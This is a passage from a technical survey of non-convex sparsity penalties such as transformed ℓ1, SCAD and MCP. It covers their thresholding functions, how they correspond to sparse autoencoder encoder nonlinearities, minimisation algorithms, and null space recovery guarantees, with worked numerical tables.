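
For TL1 the right-hand side is x/2 + λ(a+1)/(a+x). Its slope is zero where a + x = √(2λ(a+1)), and this x is positive only if λ is above a²/(2(a+1)). That gives two regimes:

- If λ is at most a²/(2(a+1)), the threshold is λ(a+1)/a, and the output grows continuously from zero.
- If λ is larger, the threshold is √(2λ(a+1)) − a/2, and the output jumps from 0 to √(2λ(a+1)) − a.

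Zhang and Xin prove the same boundary and the same two thresholds with a longer proof that uses the roots of a cubic polynomial. Both thresholds equal a/2 at the boundary, which is 0.25 for a = 1 and about 0.0045 for a = 0.1. The one-coefficient total also stops being convex for positive x at this boundary.

Above the threshold, the best x makes the derivative zero:

x + λa(a+1)/(a+x)² = y.

Multiplying out gives a cubic in x, and the largest root is the answer:

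x = (2/3)(a+y) cos(φ/3) − 2a/3 + y/3, with φ = arccos(1 − 27λa(a+1) / (2(a+y)³)).

This formula works for every positive a. Zhang and Xin note that closed forms exist for the ℓp penalty only when p is 0, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

When p is below 1, the TLp output jumps from zero to a nonzero value at the threshold for every λ > 0. This is because ρ(x)/x grows without bound as x approaches zero, so x/2 + λρ(x)/x can't be lowest there.

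The table gives outputs for λ = 0.5. At this λ, TL1 is in the continuous regime for a = 3 and in the jumping regime for a = 1 and a = 0.1.

| Penalty | Threshold | y = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 9.50 |
| TL1, a = 3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 9.96 |
| TL1, a = 1 | 0.914 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 2.94 | 9.99 |
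| TLp, a = 1, p = 0.5 | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 9.99 |
| TL1, a = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.99 | 2.99 | 9.999 |
| ℓ0 count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

TL1 with a = 3 shrinks 0.8 and 0.95 slightly more than ℓ1 does, because its slope is above 1 for entries below about 0.46. It shrinks larger entries much less.

A coefficient that stays nonzero shrinks by λρ′(x), the weight times the slope of the penalty at the output x. For TL1 this shrinkage is at most a/2 for any λ, even though raising λ beyond the boundary raises the threshold and so removes more coefficients. Under ℓ1, removing more coefficients always means shrinking the others by more.

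The table favors ℓ1 because it compares the penalties at the same λ, where the ℓ1 threshold is only half that of the ℓ0 count. To remove all coefficients of magnitude up to 1, ℓ1 needs λ = 1, which also shrinks a coefficient of 3 to 2.

### Fan and Li's three criteria

*Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (Fan and Li, 2001) lists three properties that a good penalty should give an estimate. The paper is about regression, where the entries of x are the effects of candidate variables, but the three properties concern only the threshold function.

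Sparsity means that the penalty sets small coefficients exactly to zero. For positive x, the derivative of the total is x + λρ′(x) − y. If y is below the smallest value of x + λρ′(x), the total increases as x moves up from 0, so 0 is the best choice. A penalty therefore produces zeros if that smallest value is positive.

Continuity means that a small change in y never causes a jump in the output. Fan and Li want continuity because jumps make a model's predictions unstable. A positive output x satisfies x + λρ′(x) = y. If the left side rises steadily from x = 0, the output rises steadily with y. If the left side falls first, the output jumps past the values of x where it falls. Under TL1 with a = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, moving y from 0.998 to 1.000 changes the output from 0 to 0.95. Zhang and Xin mention that the jump also has an advantage, because it separates the non-zero coefficients from the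 trivial ones more clearly.

The last property is that large coefficients should have little bias. The penalty shrinks a coefficient by λρ′(x), so this holds if the slope ρ′(x) reaches zero, or gets close to it, for large x.

The ℓ0 count gives sparsity without bias, but its estimate jumps at the threshold. The ℓ1 penalty is sparse and continuous, but it shrinks every coefficient it keeps by λ, and Fan and Li point out that no other ℓp penalty is both sparse and continuous. TL1 is sparse for every a and λ and has little bias on large entries, but it is continuous only while its threshold is at most a/2. With a = 0.1, it can't remove anything above 0.05 without a jump, and removing everything up to 1 continuously requires an a of at least 2. TL1 still has clearly less bias than ℓ1 at that setting. With a = 2 and a threshold of 1, it shrinks 3 to 2.83, while ℓ1 with the same threshold shrinks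 it to 2.

If a penalty produces a continuous thresholding rule, it must shrink coefficients just above the threshold almost to zero, because the rule's output rises from zero there. The bias criterion can therefore be met only for coefficients well above the threshold.

### Other penalties

Fan and Li designed a penalty that meets all three criteria, the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD). It has the same slope as ℓ1 up to t = λ. From there the slope falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = sλ, for some s above 2. Its threshold function has three pieces:

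- for y up to 2λ, the soft threshold;
- for y between 2λ and sλ, the output ((s−1)y − sλ)/(s−2);
- for y above sλ, y itself.

With λ = 0.5 and s = 3.7, SCAD shrinks 0.8 to 0.3, as ℓ1 does, shrinks 1.2 to 0.82, and leaves values above 1.85 unchanged. Fan and Li chose 3.7 by assuming normally distributed coefficients and looking for the s with the smallest expected squared error. In their simulations, it did about as well as choosing s from the data.

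The minimax concave penalty (MCP) is simpler. Its slope falls from t = 0 and reaches zero at t = mλ. For m above 1, the output is m(y − λ)/(m − 1) when y is between λ and mλ, and y when y is beyond mλ.

*Regularized Deep Learning with Nonconvex Penalties* (Vettam and John, 2019) collects the formulas for SCAD, MCP and several smooth alternatives as penalties on neural network weights. The next table lists most of these alongside TLp, tanh and log(1 + t²). The shape parameters are σ, γ, s and m, where γ is the rate at which a penalty rises near zero.

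| Penalty | ρ(t) for positive t | Slope at zero | For large t | Threshold function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓp, p below 1 | t^p | infinite | keeps growing | always jumps |
| Logarithmic | log(1 + t/σ) | 1/σ | keeps growing | jumps if λ > σ² |
| Logarithm of the square | log(1 + t²) | 0 | keeps growing | sets nothing to zero |
| TL1 | (a+1)t / (a+t) | (a+1)/a | levels off at a + 1 | jumps if λ > a²/(2(a+1)) |
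| TLp, p below 1 | (a+1)t^p / (a+t^p) | infinite | levels off at a + 1 | always jumps |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−γt) | γ | levels off at 1 | jumps if λ > 1/γ² |
| tanh | tanh(γt) | γ | levels off at 1 | jumps if λ > 1.30/γ² |
| SCAD | t up to λ, then bends | 1 | constant from sλ on, at (s+1)λ/2 | continuous |
| MCP | t − t²/(2mλ) up to mλ | 1 | constant from mλ on, at mλ/2 | continuous if m > 1 |

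The middle piece of SCAD, for t between λ and sλ, is ρ(t) = (2sλt − t² − λ²) / (2(s−1)λ). The shapes of SCAD and MCP depend on λ, so changing λ changes both their overall weight and the point where they become flat.

The threshold functions of the TL1, logarithmic, exponential, tanh and MCP penalties can all be continuous or discontinuous depending on the parameters, as the last column shows, although Zhang and Xin call TL1 unique in this respect. All five penalties have a finite slope at zero and bounded curvature. The threshold function is continuous when the misfit ½(y − x)² curves upward more than the weighted penalty λρ curves downward. For TL1 and the logarithmic, exponential and tanh penalties, this happens once λ is small enough. For MCP, λρ″ is −1/m up to t = mλ, so it happens only if m is above 1, whatever λ is.

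Fan and Li's condition for continuity, that x + λρ′(x) be smallest at x = 0, is slightly too weak for tanh. With γ = 1 and λ = 1.4, tanh meets this condition, but the sum dips further out without getting as low as it is at x = 0. This dip makes the output jump from one non-zero value to another.

For the exponential penalty with e^(−γ) = 0.01, every λ up to about 0.047 gives both sparsity and continuity. Vettam and John's range for this penalty, about 0.017 to 0.047, is also too narrow. Their lower limit comes from a formula that puts the minimum of t + λρ′(t) at a negative t when λ is that small. Over t ≥ 0, the minimum is at t = 0 and is positive, so the lower limit is unnecessary.

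### Growing forever and shrinking large entries

Vettam and John leave the logarithmic penalty out of their experiments because it keeps growing and therefore biases large values. The bias depends on the slope, though, and the slope of the logarithmic penalty also goes to zero. With λ = 0.5, an entry whose output is 10 loses

- 0.5 under ℓ1,
- 0.08 under ℓp with p = 0.5,
- 0.045 under the logarithmic penalty with σ = 1,
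- 0.008 under TL1 with a = 1,
- 0.00002 under the exponential penalty with γ = 1,
- nothing under SCAD with s = 3.7.

These are differences of degree, and for most purposes 0.045 out of 10 is already negligible.

Whether a penalty levels off matters more when an optimiser compares whole vectors, because a penalty can have a small slope at every large entry and still have a large value there. In the counterexample with the true vector (−9, 0, 0), the square-root penalty failed because its value at the single large entry was 3, although its slope at 9 is only 1/6. TL1, the exponential penalty and tanh are bounded, while ℓp and the logarithmic penalties are not.

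The drawback of levelling off very fast is that the penalty barely shrinks a large entry, even one that should be zero. The exponential penalty with γ = 1 has a slope of about 0.00005 at an entry of 10, so it has almost no effect on that entry during gradient descent, and only the misfit can bring the entry down. TL1 with a = 1 has a slope of 0.017 at the same point, about 360 times as large.

### Why log(1 + x²) leaves small entries above zero

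A penalty with zero slope at the origin fails the sparsity criterion. The best-known example is log(1 + x²), which Olshausen and Field used in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, the paper that made sparse coding popular. They looked for a dictionary that describes small patches of natural images with few active coefficients, and found qualitatively similar dictionaries with −e^(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x| as penalties. They used log(1 + x²) for their main result, a set of 192 localised and oriented patterns that resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

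The slope of this penalty is 2x/(1 + x²), which is zero at x = 0. In the one-coefficient problem, the derivative of the total at x = 0 is therefore −y. For any positive y, moving x slightly above zero lowers the total, so the solution is never zero. For small y the penalty behaves like λx², and the solution is about y/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.5, small inputs shrink by about half, so 0.1 becomes 0.05 and 0.001 becomes 0.0005. An output of 10 is only about 0.1 below its input.

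The codes of Olshausen and Field are sparse in a different sense from the ℓ0 count. They wanted each coefficient to be usually near zero and occasionally large, and they measured this by kurtosis, which is high for such distributions. Kurtosis was 20 with the learned dictionary and 7.0 with the random one they started from. The ℓ0 count of such a code would be close to the total number of coefficients unless someone chose a cutoff below which a value counts as zero.

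In an SAE, the ReLU can produce exact zeros under any penalty, but the penalty still has to push weak feature values down to zero. The push from log(1 + x²) fades as the feature value x approaches zero. At x = 0.01, its slope is 0.02, compared with 1 for ℓ1 and 9.1 for TL1 with a = 0.1.

### From a penalty to an encoder

The ReLU is itself the threshold function of a penalty. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show this by starting from sparse coding with a known dictionary A and offset b, where the task is to minimise

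½‖y − (Ax + b)‖² + λP(x).

Proximal gradient descent alternates between two operations. It takes a step downhill on the misfit, ignoring the penalty, and then applies the penalty's threshold function to every entry. If the search starts at x = 0 with a step size of 1, the downhill step leads to Aᵀ(y − b), which lists how strongly y − b overlaps with each direction. Writing T for the threshold function, the code after one round is

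x = T(Aᵀ(y − b)).

Zhu and colleagues then replace Aᵀ with a matrix W and −Aᵀb with an offset c, and let training adjust both freely. The result, x = T(Wy + c), is the encoder of an SAE with T as its nonlinearity. They derive T for three penalties on non-negative codes. The last row of the table adds TL1, which their result does not cover. In that row, t is the TL1 threshold and g(u) is the cubic root given earlier.

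| Penalty on a non-negative code | What the encoder does to an input u |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 with weight λ | shifted ReLU: u − λ if positive, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ0 count with weight λ | JumpReLU: u from √(2λ) upwards, otherwise 0 |
| A fixed limit on the count | TopK: keeps the largest inputs up to the limit |
| TL1 with weight λ | g(u) above t, otherwise 0 |

Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to choosing an encoder nonlinearity. Zhu and colleagues use this to design a new nonlinearity, AbsTopK. They allow negative codes but still limit the number of nonzero entries, so AbsTopK keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. One feature can then be positive for "man" and negative for "woman", where a ReLU encoder would need two features.

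Different penalties can produce the same thresholding rule. With m = 1, MCP has a hard threshold at λ, exactly like a count with weight λ²/2, and Fan and Li had already noted that a smoother penalty can give the same hard threshold as the count. A JumpReLU encoder could therefore correspond to a continuous penalty as well as to the ℓ0 count.

Zhu and colleagues also use the correspondence to explain why JumpReLU and TopK beat ReLU. They argue that a plain ReLU corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty whose weight has gone to zero, so it hardly enforces sparsity. This is doubtful, because the encoder has a learned offset. A plain ReLU with an offset of −0.5 does the same thing as a shifted ReLU with λ = 0.5, and they note in their own proof that gradient descent can learn such an offset for each feature. The better explanation is probably that lowering the offset in a ReLU encoder removes more weak activations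 but also lowers every feature value that remains.

One round of proximal gradient descent is also far from solving the sparse coding problem. If we scale the columns of Candès and colleagues' three-entry dictionary to length 1 and let y be (1, 1) again, the correct code is now (0, 1.41, 0). The overlaps Aᵀy are (1.34, 1.41, 1.34), since all three columns point in roughly the same direction. A hard threshold at 1 keeps all three, and the reconstruction is (2.8, 2.8). Only a threshold between 1.34 and 1.41 gives the correct code.

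The step size of 1 is also too large for Zhang and Xin's proof that repeated steps keep lowering the TL1 objective. The proof requires a step size below 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The SAEs of Zhu and colleagues have 16 times as many directions as the activation vectors have dimensions. If the columns of A have length 1, ‖A‖² is at least 16, so the step size would have to be below 1/16. The free W and c are meant to compensate for the crude first step, but the derivation doesn't show how well they do so.

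### What TL1 implies for an encoder

A TL1 encoder lies between ReLU and JumpReLU. As a goes to infinity, it becomes the shifted ReLU, and as a goes to zero, it becomes JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). The next table compares encoders that all have a threshold of 1. For TL1, this requires λ = 0.667 when a = 2 and λ = 0.5625 when a = 1.

| Encoder | u = 1.1 | u = 1.5 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
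| Shifted ReLU | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| TL1, a = 2 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 2.83 |
| TL1, a = 1 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| JumpReLU | 1.10 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

With a = 2, the encoder is at the boundary between the regimes. Its output rises continuously but very steeply from zero, then approaches u from below. With a = 1, the output jumps to 0.5 at the threshold.

In the continuous regime, the slope of the output just above the threshold is 1/(1 − λ/λ*), where λ* = a²/(2(a+1)) is the boundary of the regime. The slope is 2 at half the boundary value and infinite at the boundary. An encoder with λ just below λ* is still continuous, but a small change in u near the threshold changes the feature value a lot. For a stable encoder, λ should stay well below λ*, which keeps the threshold well below a/2.

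Training is easier in the continuous regime because ordinary gradients describe how the output depends on W, c, a and λ, except at the threshold, where the function has a corner as ReLU does. In the jumping regime, as with JumpReLU, gradients on individual inputs do not account for the jump.

Using TL1 in the loss of an SAE differs from using it in the encoder. With a ReLU encoder and a TL1 penalty in the loss, the nonlinearity is still the one that corresponds to ℓ1, and training has to reduce shrinkage by adjusting W and c. A TL1 encoder with a = 1 maps 0.9 to 0, 1.1 to 0.72 and 3 to 2.93. A ReLU encoder can't match all three values, because the same offset sets both the threshold and the feature values. Scaling up a row of W to compensate for the offset matches at most two of them. The penalty in the loss can therefore favour outputs that the encoder can't produce.

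## Minimising a non-convex penalty when the dictionary is known

For a single coefficient there are only two candidates for the best value, zero and one non-zero number, and comparing their totals settles the matter. With a whole dictionary the entries of x depend on one another and there are far more candidates. The task is now to minimise

½‖y − Ax‖² + λP(x)

for a known matrix A. When the data contain no noise, researchers set λ very small, so that Ax = y holds almost exactly and P chooses among the solutions.

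### Why concavity creates local minima

Suppose the non-zero entries of a solution x correspond to linearly dependent columns of A. Then there is a non-zero vector v, supported on the same entries, with Av = 0, so x + v and x − v fit the data as well as x. If v is small, strict concavity makes the average penalty of x + v and x − v lower than the penalty of x, so at least one of them improves on x. Zhang and Xin use this argument to prove that every local minimum of the TL1 problem uses linearly independent columns. Each local minimum therefore has at most as many non-zero entries as A has rows, and there are finitely many of them. The same argument covers TLp because only strict concavity is required.

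The number of local minima is finite but can be very large. If a solution uses independent columns, any move that keeps Ax = y must make some zero entry non-zero. For p below 1, the penalty has infinite slope at zero, so a small move adds more penalty at that entry than it can remove from the others. Every such solution is therefore a local minimum. A random 64×256 matrix has more than 10^61 such minima, roughly one for each choice of 64 columns.

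Under TL1 the slope at zero is finite, so only some of these solutions are local minima. As a goes to zero, the slope at zero grows without limit and the slope at any fixed non-zero entry vanishes, so all of these solutions are local minima once a is small enough. In the three-entry example, where the solutions are (t, 1 − 3t, t), the wrong vector (1/3, 0, 1/3) is a local minimum for every a. The right vector (0, 1, 0) becomes a local minimum once a is below about 4.45, and the global minimum once a is below 1. But lowering a also makes the wrong vector harder to leave. For a search to get from it to the right one, the penalty has to rise by 0.24 when a = 1, by 0.33 when a = 0.5 and by 0.67 when a = 0.1.

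When p is below 1, the zero vector is a local minimum of the full objective for any λ. Algorithms usually start at zero, so an algorithm for TLp has to smooth the penalty to move away from that point.

### Iterative thresholding

The simplest algorithm repeats the proximal gradient round that gave the SAE encoder. With step size μ, each round adds μAᵀ(y − Ax) to x and then applies the TL1 threshold function, with weight λμ, to every entry.

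Zhang and Xin prove that the objective never increases if μ is below 1/‖A‖², because each iteration exactly minimises an upper bound that equals the objective at the current x. They also prove that the steps shrink to zero and that any limit point is a fixed point of the iteration. A fixed point may still be a poor local minimum.

The proof assumes that λ and a are fixed, but the version Zhang and Xin recommend, TL1IT-s1, changes λ in every round. The user supplies a guess k for the number of non-zero entries, and the algorithm sets λ so that the threshold falls at the k-th or (k+1)-th largest value before thresholding. Early in a run, this moves λ back and forth between the continuous and jumping regimes. Zhang and Xin found that runs from random starting points could get stuck, especially when A was ill-conditioned or had nearly parallel columns, so they started from the result of about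 20 iterations of an ℓ1 solver.

### The difference-of-convex algorithm

Another approach turns the non-convex problem into a series of ℓ1 problems. TL1 is the difference of two convex functions:

ρ(t) = ((a+1)/a)|t| − (a+1)t² / (a(a+|t|)).

The first part is ℓ1, scaled to have TL1's slope at zero. The second part is smooth, and subtracting it makes the penalty level off. The difference-of-convex algorithm (DCA), which Zhang and Xin call DCATL1 when they apply it to this penalty, works as follows:

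1. Replace the second part by its tangent at the current x.
2. Minimise the result, which is convex.
3. Repeat from the new x.

A convex function lies above its tangents, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function gives an upper bound on the objective. Minimising the bound therefore can't raise the objective, for the same reason as in iterative thresholding. The convex problem in step 2 has no closed-form solution, so an inner loop alternates between solving a system of linear equations and applying a soft threshold.

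The penalty applied to an entry at each step depends on the entry's current size. Its slope is λ(a+1)/a at zero, but only λρ′(xᵢ) at a positive value xᵢ. For a single coefficient with y = 3, λ = 0.5 and a = 1, the algorithm starts from zero, moves to 2, then 2.89, then 2.93, and converges to the correct value of 2.94. With y = 0.95, the same start fails. The first step is a soft threshold at 1, which returns 0, so every later step also returns 0, even though 0.51 has a lower objective value.

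If the algorithm starts at zero, its first step is an ordinary ℓ1 problem, and later steps try to improve on that solution. Zhang and Xin report that this start usually led to the true vector or very close to it, while random starts often got stuck. They also ran the scheme with MCP, SCAD and the exponential penalty.

They prove that the objective falls and converges, that the steps shrink to zero, and that any limit point is stationary, meaning it satisfies the first-order condition for a minimum. The theorem guarantees that a limit point exists only when λ is above ‖y‖²/(2(a+1)). For a 64×256 matrix of standard normal entries and a true vector with 24 non-zero entries of typical size 1, this bound is about 380 when a = 1. Their experiments used λ = 0.00001, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a limit point for them.

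### Reweighted least squares for TLp

For p below 1, Li and colleagues combine DCA with iteratively reweighted least squares. The basic idea is to write |t|^p as t² times |t|^(p−2), treat the second factor as a fixed weight computed from the last iterate, and so replace a steep penalty by something close to a quadratic. Their algorithm, IRLSTLp, starts with x = 0 and a smoothing number ε = 1, and then repeats three steps:

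1. Give each entry the weight wᵢ = (xᵢ² + ε^κ)^((p−2)/2), where κ is a constant between 3 and 5. Small entries get large weights, and ε keeps the weights finite.
2. Minimise ½‖y − Ax‖² plus λ(a+1) times the sum of wᵢxᵢ²/(a+|xᵢ|^p).
3. Find the (s+1)-th largest entry, where s is the expected number of non-zero entries, and divide it by a constant. If the result is below ε, it becomes the new ε.

Step 2 is a convex problem without a closed-form solution, so DCA solves it in an inner loop. Here the split is

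t²/(a+|t|^p) = t²/a − |t|^(p+2)/(a(a+|t|^p)),

and replacing the last term by its tangent leaves a quadratic. Each inner step is therefore a single system of linear equations.

Li and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of the outer loop with exact constraints. If A satisfies a null space condition, which limits how concentrated the vectors with Av = 0 can be, and ε goes to zero, the iterates converge to a vector with at most s non-zero entries. For the inner loop they prove much the same as Zhang and Xin did for DCATL1. They acknowledge that neither result covers the algorithm they run. The idealised version has (a+|xᵢ|^p)^(2/p) in the denominator of step 2. Because this is hard to handle, they replace part of it with its value at the previous iterate. The convergence proof no longer works after this replacement, and they leave the question open. Instead of a proof, they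 plot the error in two runs, which levels off after about 40 to 50 outer iterations.

The gap is larger than a missing proof, because the replacement also changes which penalty the algorithm minimises. The new expression has the right value at the current iterate but the wrong slope. Working out the slope shows that once ε has reached zero, the points where the iteration can settle are stationary points for the penalty

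ρ(t) + ((a+1)(2−p)/p) · log(1 + |t|^p/a)

instead of ρ(t) alone. The extra logarithm keeps growing with t. For a = 0.1 and p = 1, an entry of 10 contributes 1.7 times as much as an entry of 1, compared with 1.09 times under TL1. TL1 itself reaches 1.7 only at an a of about 0.8. If the code follows the published algorithm, its results therefore describe a milder penalty than the values of a and p suggest.

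### Which shape recovers the most vectors

To compare shapes, Li and colleagues drew 64×256 matrices with standard normal entries and random true vectors x₀ with 14 to 32 non-zero entries. They computed y without noise, set λ to 0.000001 and started at zero. A trial succeeded if the relative error ‖x − x₀‖/‖x₀‖ was below 0.001. Each success rate comes from 100 trials. Zhang and Xin had run similar sweeps over a for TL1. The last column of the table gives the relaxation degree of the best setting, computed from the formula.

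| Algorithm | Held fixed | Values tried | Best | Relaxation degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLSTLp | p = 0.7 | a = 0.1, 1, 100, 10,000 | a = 1 | 0.0022 |
| IRLSTLp | a = 5 | p = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | p = 0.7 | 0.0045 |
| DCATL1 | p = 1 | a = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 2, 10 | a = 1 | 0.031 |
| TL1IT-s1 | p = 1 | a = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 100 | a = 1 | 0.022 |

The TL1IT-s1 sweep used 128×512 matrices with slightly correlated columns and a looser success criterion of 0.01. In every sweep, the best value fell inside the range tried. With p = 0.7, setting a = 0.1 did clearly worse than a = 1, and the results approached those of the ℓp penalty when a was large.

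The agreement on a = 1 depends on the scale of the true entries. If they had been ten times larger, the best a for TL1 would probably have been about 10.

Li and colleagues then held the relaxation degree fixed and varied a and p together, with 24 non-zero entries in the true vector.

| a, p (relaxation degree 0.0042) | Success | a, p (relaxation degree 0.00024) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18, 0.9 | 76% | 0.12, 0.7 | 58% |
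| 0.3, 0.85 | 75% | 0.23, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.54, 0.8 | 84% | 0.5, 0.6 | 58% |
| 1.1, 0.75 | 79% | 1.3, 0.55 | 62% |
| 4, 0.7 | 79% | 1,000, 0.5 | 67% |

With 100 trials, a success rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the differences within each group could be chance, and the tests could have missed real differences of several points. The gap between the two groups' averages, 79% and 62%, is far too large to be chance. In a map of success rates for a from 1 to 5 and p from 0.1 to 1, areas of similar success also roughly followed the curves of constant relaxation degree.

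In this experiment, the penalties closer to the ℓ0 count did worse. Li and colleagues tested a wider range of relaxation degrees on true vectors with 20, 24 and 28 non-zero entries. In all three cases, as the relaxation degree fell, the success rate rose to a peak and then dropped.

They explain the drop by the objective becoming more non-convex and harder to minimise. That fits their remark that starting near the true vector raises the success rate, since a better start can only help if the search was missing a minimum. They explain the low success at large relaxation degrees by the iterations being more likely to stop at a local minimum far from the sparsest solution, and Zhang and Xin give the same reason for large a. But a nearly convex penalty has few local minima, so a more likely reason is the one in the three-entry example, where for a above 1 the wrong vector has the lower penalty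 and even a perfect optimiser would return it. The two kinds of failure can be distinguished by comparing the penalty of the returned vector with that of the true vector. The penalty's shape caused the failure if the returned vector has the lower penalty, and the search caused it if the returned vector has the higher one.

The best penalty shape for sparse coding is therefore a compromise between closeness to the count and ease of minimisation, and the best compromise depends on the algorithm. DCATL1 did best at a relaxation degree of about 0.03, and IRLSTLp did best at around 0.002 to 0.005. When Li and colleagues ran both on TL1, the two algorithms did about equally well for larger a, but IRLSTLp recovered more vectors at a = 0.1 and a = 0.01. The extra logarithm may be part of the reason, since it makes the penalty milder where TL1 is sharpest.

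### Runtimes

Li and colleagues timed the three algorithms on TL1 in eight settings, four with 64×256 matrices and four with 64×1024. Each setting has 1,000 problems (100 trials at each of ten sparsity levels), so the total time in seconds equals the average time per problem in milliseconds.

| Algorithm | Total time per setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TL1IT | 15 to 128 s | lowest throughout |
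| IRLSTLp, p = 1 | 19 to 145 s | highest at small a |
| DCATL1 | 49 to 690 s | close to IRLSTLp at larger a |

TL1IT was faster than IRLSTLp in six of the eight settings, and DCATL1 took 1.8 to 9.4 times as long as IRLSTLp. Li and colleagues report starting their runs at zero, whereas Zhang and Xin started TL1IT from an ℓ1 solution, so a worse starting point may partly explain TL1IT's low success rate.

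The second shape parameter was not worth the extra running time on matrices of this kind. With a = 1 and p = 0.8, IRLSTLp recovered about as many vectors as DCATL1 and as a reweighted least squares method for the plain ℓp penalty with p = 0.5, but it took 47 to 62 seconds in total, compared with 8 to 10 for the ℓp method. The case for tuning both parameters depends on matrices with nearly parallel columns.

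All of these algorithms are too slow for the data that SAEs are trained on. At 0.02 seconds per problem, one such computer would take five years to process the 8 billion activation vectors of Bricken and colleagues, even with a fixed dictionary of only 256 directions.

### Continuation

With a fixed shape, one choice of a and p has to be both easy to minimise and close to the ℓ0 count. Continuation instead changes the shape during the run. It starts by minimising with an easy shape, such as ℓ1 or a large value of a, then repeatedly sharpens the shape a little and minimises again from the last result. The easy problem is meant to lead close to the right solution, and the sharper ones to correct the remaining error. In SAE training, p-annealing does this by lowering p as training goes on.

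The coefficient y = 0.95 with λ = 0.5 shows how continuation can help. DCA started from zero stayed at 0 under TL1 with a = 1. With continuation, ℓ1 gives 0.45, TL1 with a = 3 moves this to 0.44, and TL1 with a = 1 moves it to 0.51, the correct value. Sharpening the penalty further, to a = 0.1, makes the search fail. The best value is then 0, with a total of 0.451, but the search moves up to 0.89, with a total of 0.496. The earlier stages left the coefficient nonzero, and small steps can no longer bring it back to 0.

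Continuation can also fail from the start. In the three-entry example, the ℓ1 solution is the wrong vector (1/3, 0, 1/3). This vector is a local minimum of TL1 for every a, so continuation stays there no matter how slowly a decreases.

The algorithms above contain mild forms of continuation. DCATL1 solves an ℓ1 problem first, and the shrinking ε in IRLSTLp makes the penalty sharper near zero as the iterates become sparser. Zhang and Xin's other thresholding algorithm, TL1IT-s2, comes closest to full continuation. It changes a in every round to stay on the boundary between the continuous and jumping regimes. On that boundary the threshold equals a/2, so a is twice the (k+1)-th largest value before thresholding. As x approaches a solution with k non-zero entries, that value goes to zero, and so does a.

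TL1IT-s2 never did better than TL1IT-s1, which keeps a = 1 throughout. Zhang and Xin suspect that TL1IT-s2 suffers from using only continuous thresholds, while TL1IT-s1 can also use discontinuous ones. The comparison tested one schedule and has no published success rates, so it is weak evidence about slower or differently timed schedules. But it shows that ending with a penalty closer to the ℓ0 count is not an advantage in itself, even when the penalty approaches the count gradually.

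## Recovery guarantees for linear measurements

Even an optimiser that always found the global minimum could return the wrong vector, as ℓ1 does in the three-entry example. Recovery theorems give conditions on the dictionary under which this can't happen. The setting is an unknown vector x with N entries, at most s of them non-zero, and M measurements, with M smaller than N:

y = Ax + e.

The matrix A is known, and the noise e has length at most ε. The guarantees are uniform, meaning that the same matrix must work for every x with at most s non-zero entries. Without noise, they give conditions under which minimising P(z) over all z with Az = y recovers x.

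### The null space property

Two vectors with the same measurements differ by a null vector, that is, a vector v with Av = 0. For a set S of positions, write v_S for the vector that agrees with v on S and is zero elsewhere. A matrix has the null space property of order s for a penalty P if

P(v_S) < P(v − v_S)

for every non-zero null vector v and every set S of at most s positions.

This property is sufficient for recovery. Suppose the non-zero entries of x are in S, and let x + v be another solution. Adding v lowers the penalty on S by at most P(v_S) and adds P(v − v_S) outside S, so the total rises. The property is also necessary. If it fails for some v and S, then −v_S and v − v_S have the same measurements, and the penalty of v − v_S is no larger than that of −v_S. So −v_S is not the unique minimiser of P, although it has at most s non-zero entries.

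In the three-entry example, the null vectors are the multiples of (1, −3, 1). For the ℓp penalty, the property of order 1 requires 3^p < 2, which gives the limit of about 0.63 on p found earlier. In *On the Null Space Constant for ℓp Minimization*, Chen and Gu (2014) study the null space constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the left side of the property's inequality to the right. This constant must be below 1 for recovery. In the example it is 3^p/2, which is 1.5 for p = 1 and 0.87 for p = 0.5.

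The null space constant never rises as p falls. Chen and Gu prove that it is continuous in p, down to the ℓ0 count at p = 0, and that for a random matrix with independent, continuously distributed entries, it strictly falls as p falls, with probability 1. In a random 64×256 matrix of this kind, any 64 columns are linearly independent, so every vector with up to 32 non-zero entries is the sparsest solution for its measurements. By continuity, the ℓp penalty recovers all of these vectors once p is small enough. Nobody has a fast general way to find how small p must be, because computing the constant is NP-hard.

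### The role of a

A smaller p can therefore only improve the uniform guarantee, but the parameter a has almost no effect on it. Every multiple of a null vector is also a null vector, and for very small multiples TLp is nearly proportional to the ℓp penalty. So TLp can have the null space property only if ℓp also has it, or if the two sides of the ℓp inequality are equal for some null vector.

Conversely, if ℓp has the property, TLp has it for every a. It is enough to check the set S that holds the s largest entries of v. The ratio of the two penalties at an entry of size t is

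ρ(t)/t^p = (a+1)/(a+t^p),

which falls as t grows. Every entry in S is at least as large as every entry outside it, so replacing ℓp by TLp shrinks the left side of the inequality relative to the right. For p = 1 this result is not new. Zhang and Xin credit Tran and Webster with proving it for a wide class of concave penalties.

Apart from ties, TLp and ℓp with the same p therefore have the same uniform guarantee. Zhang and Xin give an example in which TL1 has the null space property and ℓ1 lacks it, but the example is a tie because its null vectors are the multiples of (1, −2, 1), whose middle entry equals the other two combined in absolute value. They leave open whether a random matrix can have the property for TL1 but not for ℓ1. It probably cannot, since an exact tie should have probability zero in a random matrix.

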